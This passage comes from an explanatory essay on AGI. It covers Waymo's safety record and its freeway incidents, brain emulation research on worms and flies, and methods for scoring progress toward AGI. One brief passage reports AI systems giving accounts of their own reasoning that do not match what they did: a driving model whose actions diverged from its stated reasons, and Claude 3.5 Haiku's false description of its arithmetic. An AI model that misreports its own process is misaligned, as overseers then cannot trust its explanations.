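Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

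The choice of reference group matters for driving systems, as it does for AGI. Average drivers include people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, so beating the average is easier than beating a careful driver. In 2022 Waymo compared its system with a computer model of a driver who is always sober and attentive. In a small set of simulated fatal crashes, Waymo's system avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver avoided 62.5%, a smaller advantage than the system has over average drivers.

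The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than typical human drivers on the streets where they normally operate. A system can evidently drive this safely without being able to do most other things people do.

### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, while the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris on Interstate 280, another Waymo car reached a "traffic break", in which patrol cars with flashing lights slow or stop the traffic behind them so that people can work safely on the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car edged toward a gap beside the patrol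 cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car eventually returned to its lane.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before the department lifts the ban, it wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

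Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs in April. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger who was on Route 101 that month said his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away".

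The filing gives two possible causes for the May incidents. The cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or they may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The scores in the earlier example show how the second could happen. If the penalty is 50 points for staying behind a suddenly slowing truck and 20 for crossing a line of cones, the planner will cross the cones. It could detect every cone correctly and still not treat them as a sign that the lane is closed.

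*Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026) points to another difficulty: roadworks make the real road differ from the car's map. A system that relies on its map may drive very well for months and then have to choose between the map and what its sensors detect.

By June 29, Waymo had updated the software on all its driverless freeway cars. The update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, give those zones more priority and slow cars down when they might be in one. But the cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had taken freeways out of the cars' operating domain. It attributed the new incidents to unusual circumstances, a less informative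 explanation than the one it gave for the incidents in May.

The June update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles when the cars detect a possible construction zone. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was for debris, so that improvement may not have applied. If so, the engineers fixed the response to police around construction zones but left much the same problem in traffic breaks for debris.

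None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so the injury-crash figures don't include them. They were still dangerous, because people working in a closed lane rely on cars staying out of it. The shared software adds to the danger because a fleet of identical systems can easily make the same mistake on one day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do independently.

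People also drive into work zones, and crashes there kill roughly 900 people a year in the United States. Without figures for how often people enter closed freeway lanes, you can't tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often per mile than human drivers do.

### What a human driver knows

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind, because a police officer swerving in front of him with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. He relied on knowing what police officers do and why they might want cars to stay back, most of which people learn outside a car.

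Two other Waymo recalls involve a similar gap. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped for school buses but sometimes set off again while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo says in the filing that it had designed features to avoid holding up buses, which is a good idea in general but a bad one when children are crossing the road. Most human drivers know why they have to stop, so they don't leave early to avoid delaying the bus.

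In the other case, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection until something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its software to address this on November 6. A person would realize that an officer hidden from view was still there and that the last instruction still applied.

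The cars predict the movements of pedestrians and cyclists well enough to avoid hitting them, which takes some model of what people do and intend. They seem to be weaker when the right action depends on the purpose of a rule or signal, especially in unusual scenes. This is partly a guess, because the same behavior could come from a mistake in sensing, prediction or planning.

### Does driving everywhere require general intelligence?

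In 2021 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had repeatedly missed his deadlines for self-driving cars, wrote that generalized self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI". Hogan gives a good reason to think so: driving is social as well as a matter of following rules. Drivers wave one another through, read pedestrians' faces and improvise when traffic lights fail. A driver might need to understand a handwritten detour sign, or a farmer who explains that the bridge ahead won't hold the car's weight. Almost anything can happen on or near a road, so a system that could deal with all of it would need to know a great deal about the world.

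LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of thousands of times as far as a learner does and still encounter scenes they can't interpret. The teenager starts with 16 years of experience of objects and people, and LeCun thinks machines need something similar.

The opposing argument is that most strange scenes can be handled with an ordinary response. Hogan didn't need to know what a traffic break was, because slowing down and staying behind the police was enough. A system could have a narrow rule for this, just as Deep Blue had a rating for an exposed king. If a few cautious responses cover nearly everything, engineers can add the exceptions as they find them. Hogan himself expects Waymo's cars to improve "recall by recall". A system that can't make sense of a scene can stop and ask a person.

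How far this works depends on whether stopping is safe and whether a person is available. Stopping in a quiet street usually does little harm, but stopping on a freeway or a railroad crossing can kill someone. Remote staff can help one confused car, but they can't help a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo had to take its cars off the road (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo said at the time that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but that some sent requests to remote staff to confirm this, and the requests piled up.

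The two sides are partly talking about different things. Driving more safely than people in selected places doesn't require general intelligence, since Waymo's cars do it. Driving everywhere probably requires broad knowledge of how people and objects behave, because unusual situations are too varied for anyone to write a rule for each. But even a perfect Level 5 system wouldn't have to prepare a payroll, prove a theorem or write a condolence letter, so it would still be narrow AI under the definition of AGI.

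Winning at chess turned out not to take general intelligence, and driving may also be possible without the abilities that people rely on for it. But a car is less likely than Deep Blue to do without them completely, because no amount of computing power lets a car work out exactly what a police officer will do next.

### General models inside the car

Developers have started to build more general models into driving systems, partly to deal with scenes that their driving data doesn't cover. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a design with two main routes from the sensors to a decision. One combines camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the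 road ahead, and the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if there is enough room to drive past.

Drivers bring this kind of knowledge from outside driving. Few recordings of driving include a burning car, but the Internet has plenty of text and pictures about fire.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, also described in 2025, produces brief reasoning about the scene before it plans a path. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only the path. It took 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 65 mph travels about nine feet. The researchers also had to train it further to make its actions agree with its reasoning. A driving model that gives a sensible reason for stopping and then doesn't stop has the same kind of mismatch as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1, but with more dangerous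 results.

General models can also help before a car drives on the road. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes. Engineers can use it to expose the driving system to events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, which it is unlikely to meet often enough on the road to learn from. Chollet would call this buying skill with practice, and it works only for events that a person or program selects to simulate.

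These additions let driving systems handle a wider range of scenes, but the systems still do only one job. A general model may even lose other abilities when engineers specialize it for driving. Adding a chatbot to the dashboard wouldn't make the driving system more general either. If the chatbot can explain what a traffic break is but can't influence the steering, the car will still try to pass the police.

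The freeway incidents also suggest that a general model isn't enough by itself. Waymo described its vision-language model almost a year before its cars entered the closure on Route 101. It is unclear whether the model misread the scene, had too little influence on the plan or played no part in it.

A more revealing test would be to explain traffic breaks to a driving system in a sentence or two, as you might to a visitor from another state, and see whether it stayed behind the next one. A system that could reliably learn new rules and local customs this way would be learning much more like people do. In 2026, Waymo was still correcting such mistakes with software updates for the whole fleet.

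## Brain emulation: copying the mechanism instead of matching the performance

A driving system can detect cyclists by any method, as long as the car avoids hitting them. Someone emulating a human driver's brain would have much less freedom, because the copy has to match the brain's internal steps as well as its results.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote an influential roadmap for doing this with a human brain. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outward results. To make this exact, suppose that a system has an internal state *x*. At each time *t* it takes an input *I*, moves to a new state by a rule *f*, and produces an output *O* by a rule *g*:

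*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

*O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

One system simulates another if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It also emulates the other system if it moves from state to state by the same rule *f*, even if its states take a different physical form.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

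### How much detail a copy needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail for modeling a brain. A level 1 model contains only high-level mental functions and the information that passes between them. Level 4 has a unit for every neuron and tracks when each one fires. Level 5 adds voltages and currents within the neuron, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals. Level 11 goes down to quantum interactions in and between molecules.

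Finer models require less understanding but more computing power. To write a level 1 model, which Sandberg and Bostrom label "Classic AI", you would have to know what each part of the mind does. At the finer levels, you need to know only how small parts affect one another, but you have to simulate enormous numbers of them.

Emulation is practical only if a system can be simulated at some level well above its atoms, without the details below that level. A program that emulates an old games console on a laptop can ignore the electric currents in the console's chips, because they affect the game only through the logic operations they carry out. But in a turbulent fluid, small swirls keep changing the large ones, so a model that leaves out the small swirls goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the console. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that emulation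 would need level 4, 5 or 6. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described which details to include as a central, unresolved question.

### Recording, mapping, fitting and running

To emulate a brain, researchers would first record its activity in a living animal. In calcium imaging, they use a microscope to film a protein that glows when a neuron is active. This can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second. That is too slow to catch many of the spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons send. Electrodes catch spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the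 roundworm *C. elegans*.

The next step is to map the connectome, the diagram of which neurons connect to which. This requires a dead brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, took about 15 years, and the team traced neurons on printed photographs with colored pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for that project to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish.

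Researchers then have to turn the map into a working model by deciding how each neuron responds to its inputs. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron keeps 90% of its charge from one step to the next and fires at 1. If it receives 0.3 at every step, its charge rises from 0.3 to 0.57, 0.81 and then 1.03, so it fires on the fourth step and resets. If it receives only 0.08 each time, the charge levels off at 0.8 and the neuron never fires.

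A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strongly each connection acts or how long the signal takes, which such a model also needs. Modelers often assume that strength is proportional to the number of connections. They also predict which chemical a neuron releases, and infer from that whether it excites or inhibits its neighbors. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, therefore calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring", running under assumed dynamics, rather than a twin of the living brain.

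Finally, the model needs a body and an environment. Without them it gets no normal input, and nobody can compare its behavior with the animal's. Researchers usually simulate both with a physics program that calculates how the limbs move and what the senses then detect.

### Why a worm is still too hard

Biologists have had the connectome of *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't reproduce everything its 302 neurons do. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, produced basic crawling. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, however, signals went only from the simulated neurons to the body, so the worm couldn't sense its surroundings or steer by them.

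BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closed this loop. Its simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. The model simulates 136 neurons in detail, fewer than half of the worm's total. Zhao and colleagues checked five of them against electrical measurements from living worms and estimated the properties of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

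The wiring is also a less complete guide than people once hoped. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes the connectome did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not directly connected to. Worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40% to 50% of their connections, so a model that combines data from many worms may not match any of them.

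Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks to predict the activity of worm neurons from earlier activity. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to extend this to about two minutes. Even if the predictions were perfect, the networks would be a simulation rather than an emulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because they don't have to reproduce the causes of the activity.

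### From the fly to the human brain

In September 2026, researchers at Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other institutions published a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. The map contains about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026). The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, matters for emulation because it turns the brain's signals into movements of the legs and wings.

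The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the review *Insect-Inspired Robots*. That is roughly 516,000 times as many as in the male fly map. The male fly map has only about 550 times as many neurons as the worm map, and that step took 40 years. The neurons also have more connections. The totals that Zanichelli and colleagues give for mapped tissue work out to about 4,400 connections per neuron in a piece of mouse cortex, compared with about 360 in an earlier map of a female fly's brain.

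| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far | What models can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | The whole nervous system, in several worms | Crawling and steering toward a chemical |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with tracing under way | Some control of the eyes and of swimming |
| Fruit fly | About 166,700, including the nerve cord | The whole brain, in both sexes | Parts of vision, feeding, grooming and walking |
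| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Activity in pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | No human behavior; researchers have run very large networks of simplified neurons to test computers |

The main obstacle to emulating a human brain is probably a lack of data rather than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, a whole brain would take up to about 2,600 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 10,000 of the best AI chips of 2025. Moving signals between so many chips would be difficult, but nobody even has the data to put in them. Uncompressed images of a human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least 2 billion one-terabyte drives,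 and they still wouldn't show how strongly each connection acts.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked around a sandy arena, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, found some banana and ate it. Dots representing its neurons lit up beside the fly. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

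*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how Eon Systems connected a simulated fly body to a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024. The model has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, wired according to the connectome of a female fly. When virtual dust lands on the fly, the program activates the neurons that detect touch on the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the program checks a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns their activity into an instruction such as walking forward, turning or grooming. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

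Controllers separate from the brain model work out how to move the body's six legs. Researchers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord does this with about 20,000 neurons, and about 1,300 neurons carry signals down to it from the brain, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. Eon used only a handful of those 1,300 and left out the nerve cord. Its engineers compare this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to predict the path, but it doesn't copy the car.

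Eon's fly also can't learn, and it has almost nothing corresponding to hunger, tiredness or interest in mating. A real fly that has just eaten may ignore more sugar, but Eon's model can't become full. Activity in the visual part of its brain looked impressive in the video but was "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

A newsletter article, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, argues that the video would look much the same if a short list of rules replaced the whole connectome. The fly would groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is a good objection to the video as evidence, but it doesn't make the brain model worthless. Shiu and colleagues had already used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and those predictions can be tested in living flies.

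Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The newsletter responds that, on this view, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses real wiring. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

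### Flies playing video games

After the male connectome was released in September, programmers made much stranger videos with it. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which each frame of the shooting game *Doom* stimulated the model's sensory neurons, and the activity of other neurons worked the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In another video, the model played *Super Mario 64* and repeatedly ran Mario into walls.

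Mineault (2026) went through the code he could find in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, named after a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The programmer behind the *Beat Saber* demonstration had said that the model was overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others. It barely used its visual input, so it had mostly memorized a sequence of movements. Other programmers had added a flexible trained network to the connectome or had trained the strengths of its connections. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in both cases.

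Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, enjoyed the videos and was glad the public was playing with real scientific data. But he says nobody has uploaded a fly. Building a working loop from the senses through an unaltered connectome to the muscles is still a research problem. Training makes this easy to miss, because a program can usually change its adjustable parts until it plays the game well.

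### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton at the University of Washington had worried about this problem for some time. Her team began an experiment in December 2025 and hurried to finish it after Eon's announcement. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, and the result walked like a fly. They posted the paper, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), as a preprint about two weeks after Eon's video.

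The "brain" was the connectome of *C. elegans*, with 82 sensory neurons, 80 neurons in between and 140 motor neurons. Brunton and colleagues set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and didn't train the network. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. A fixed random formula combined these readings into inputs for the worm's sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects a chemical in a living worm might receive information about the bend of a fly's leg.

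At the other end, an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's six legs. This network was the only part that Brunton and colleagues trained. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. They rewarded the network for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. After training, the joint angles and leg coordination were highly realistic.

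This makes no biological sense. Worms have no legs and move by wiggling, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The trained network was mainly responsible for the movement. As the legs moved, they sent rhythmic signals through the worm's neurons, and the network learned to turn the resulting patterns into the next movement. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have worked just as well as the worm's brain. The fly body doesn't need a connectome to move convincingly. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, a trained network alone made a similar virtual fly walk and fly realistically.

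The sphinx is only a partial parallel to Eon's fly, because Eon's engineers chose command neurons whose roles biologists had established by experiment, whereas Brunton's team deliberately scrambled the inputs. But Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to Eon's body model in the same way might have produced a walking fly. The video can't show whether he is right, because the legs would look the same either way.

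Good performance therefore doesn't prove that a copy is faithful. The sphinx could satisfy someone who only wanted a machine that walked like a fly, just as a calculator can satisfy someone who only wants a sum. But training an emulation's interface until the behavior looks right makes that behavior much weaker evidence that the copy is faithful.

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests scrambling the connectome as a control to see whether the model still works. If it does, the real wiring doesn't explain the model's performance. Researchers can also test a model's predictions about neurons whose recordings they didn't use in training. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2024 model of the fly's visual system that accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different sights. The researchers gave it the real wiring and trained it to detect motion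 in videos, not to reproduce recordings of those neurons. The wiring evidently contained a good deal of information about what the neurons do.

In November 2026, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a similar model of walking. According to the Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, his team connected the nerve cord's wiring to each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to turn, a group of neurons running down from the brain became active in a pattern like that in living flies. Activating these neurons while the simulated fly walked forward also made it turn. These results are much better evidence of a good copy than a realistic walk, although walking is only a small part of what a fly does.

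### How the two goals differ

AGI and brain emulation need different tests of success. A tester can judge AGI by giving people and the machine the same tasks. For an emulation of an individual, Sandberg and Bostrom require its activity to be more like that of the individual's brain than that of any other brain, so the tester also has to examine what happens inside the emulation.

Even a perfect copy might not do exactly what the original does. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. An emulated woman might order tea when the original would have ordered coffee. The copy passes if its choices fall within the range of what she might have done, and the tester needs a lot of data about her to know that range. Current methods of mapping a brain at this resolution also destroy it, so she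 and her copy could not take the same test side by side unless someone invented a harmless way to scan her.

Brain emulation and AGI also require different knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom think it could be possible to emulate a brain with little understanding of how intelligence works. Emulation requires an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbors. If these are right, memory and reasoning should emerge without anyone having explained them. AGI developers can ignore the inventory, but they need tasks, data and a training method that produces the right abilities. The history of deep learning suggests that they may not need a theory of intelligence either.

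This was a strong argument for emulation when AI had stalled, because neuroscientists at least knew what they had to copy. But it is weaker than it looks, because someone has to decide which details to include, and it is hard to know whether you can leave out a chemical without understanding what it does in the brain. Modelers already have this trouble with the worm, which has 302 neurons.

Partial success is also probably more useful in AGI than in brain emulation. If a program can do 60% of an office's tasks, the office can use it for those tasks immediately, but an emulation with 60% of the right details probably couldn't do 60% of what a person can. When Zhao and colleagues removed either the connections between neurons or the neurons' signal-carrying branches from their simulated worm, its neural activity broke down and it had trouble moving forward. An incomplete human emulation might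 similarly produce only noise, or behave like a person with a severe brain disorder.

Partial emulation is useful mainly for scientific research. Sandberg and Bostrom expected even a bare list of a brain's parts to be immensely valuable to researchers, and biologists are already using the fly connectomes to find the circuits behind particular behaviors. But a company can't sell a fly's grooming circuit the way it can sell a translation program, which probably helps explain why the field is so small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

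Emulation has a more obvious advantage in motives. A faithful copy of a kind, honest woman would start out kind and honest, because her motives are part of what the engineers copied. An AGI produced by training might have motives quite unlike a person's, or might only imitate human ones, as the language model trained on a diary does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, for this reason, some people hope AI with a brainlike design would be easier to align with human values.

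A skeptic might not put much weight on this hope, because human motives include spite and ambition as well as kindness. Nobody knows how a decent person would behave after waking up as software that others could copy, speed up or switch off. Hunger, arousal and the effects of hormones are also largely missing from Eon's fly, and modelers in general have found the chemistry behind such states much harder to include than the wiring. An early human emulation might therefore have the original's memories and skills but badly distorted feelings. As with the sphinx, pleasant behavior in a few tests wouldn't rule this out.

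Moral status (whether a being's interests matter for its own sake) is a more pressing question for emulation than for AGI, because AGI doesn't require consciousness. A faithful emulation of a person would reproduce both her statement that she is in pain and the processes that lead her to make it. If consciousness depends on those processes and not on what carries them out, the emulation is conscious too. Sandberg and Bostrom state this assumption for what they call a mind emulation. People who think consciousness requires living cells would disagree, but they could hardly be certain enough to treat the emulation as an ordinary program.

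This conflicts with one of the main reasons for building emulations. Doctors would like to test psychiatric and neurological treatments on them instead of on patients. A more faithful emulation would make the test more reliable, but it would also give us more reason to think that someone is experiencing it. Today's virtual flies don't yet pose a serious problem of this kind. Some people worried in September that the flies in the videos were suffering, and Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He doesn't support this with a general theory of consciousness, but the models omit so much of a real fly that a virtual fly's struggles in *Doom* are very poor evidence of distress.

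### Emulation as one route to AGI

A faithful emulation of a capable adult would meet a definition of AGI that compares a machine with one such person, if the emulation ran fast enough and could form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom list a similar criterion for success, that an emulation can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. They set it aside because it is hard to define, and focus on how closely the emulation resembles the original.

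The stricter definitions of AGI would exclude the same emulation. An emulated radiologist who speaks no Polish can't translate a Polish contract, so she would fall short of a standard that compares the machine with skilled adults in most fields. Developers could try to meet that standard by emulating a few hundred people with different professions and letting them work together. Unlike a switchboard connected to a thousand narrow programs, these specialists could read an unusual letter from a tenant, discuss it and agree on who should do what.

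A machine could match people at every cognitive task without containing a copy of anyone's neurons, and examining it might teach neuroscientists very little about the brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw one advantage in emulation: researchers could measure how far they still had to go, while nobody had a clear measure for AI. They also listed the possibility that AI would overtake emulation. That now looks much more likely than the reverse, because researchers are still struggling to emulate a worm.

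AI could then speed up emulation. Software already does most of the neuron tracing, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods have cut important errors to a tenth or less. A machine that matched people at scientific work could presumably improve the models too. It would still need recordings from living brains, and recording every neuron in a mammal at once faces physical limits that better software can't remove.

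## How far the systems of 2026 meet the definition

Testing whether a system is AGI requires giving it a wide range of tasks and then deciding how to interpret the results. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the results into a single percentage, while Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to keep them separate.

### Ten abilities worth ten percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, made each worth 10% of the total score, and scored two of OpenAI's models.

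| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Everything from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
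| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only the same two models. Newer models have probably overcome at least one of GPT-5's failures. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", but GPT-6 Astra did something very similar when it learned the games in ARC-AGI-3.

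### Why the averaging rule matters

GPT-5's 57% is the unweighted average of its scores on ten abilities, each out of 100: 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30.

Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a high score in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because abilities depend on one another. One alternative is the geometric mean, for which you multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean is also 0, which by this measure means it had made no progress toward AGI.

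Both rules belong to the same family. For scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the general formula is:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. If *p* is ½, you average the square roots of the scores and square the result, which gives about 49% for GPT-5. As *p* gets closer to 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and with negative values, low scores pull the result down even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

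The rule also changes which improvements look important. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 while its other scores stay the same. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Fourati is right that a single average can hide a complete failure, but his replacement has problems too. His table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0 because his calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number he uses. With GPT-5's other scores unchanged, replacing the zero with 0.0001 gives a geometric mean of about 15, and replacing it with 0.01 gives about 24.

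The result also depends on how finely you divide the abilities. GPT-5 recognized speech perfectly but scored zero for rhythm and musical judgment. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the separate hearing abilities, the hearing score drops from about 60 to almost zero. The same rule would give almost zero to a professional interpreter who had no sense of rhythm or musical judgment.

Fourati also supports the 24% figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%, the ordinary average he uses for GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because the test scores and his figures measure different things. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026, but that does not mean it was 95.8% of the way to AGI.

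The choice of averaging rule doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require an overall score of 100%, which under any averaging rule means full marks for every ability. The rule matters only for describing how far a system still has to go. Readers may take GPT-5's score of 57% to mean that it was over halfway there, but nobody could know that without knowing how hard the rest would be.

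Fourati's argument is strongest on tasks that need several abilities at once. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics despite having no long-term memory, because the test didn't require it to remember what happened the week before. Running an office does require that. Testing abilities separately can't show how much one weakness limits a system in practice.

### A profile instead of a single score

Burnell and colleagues avoid averaging across abilities. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

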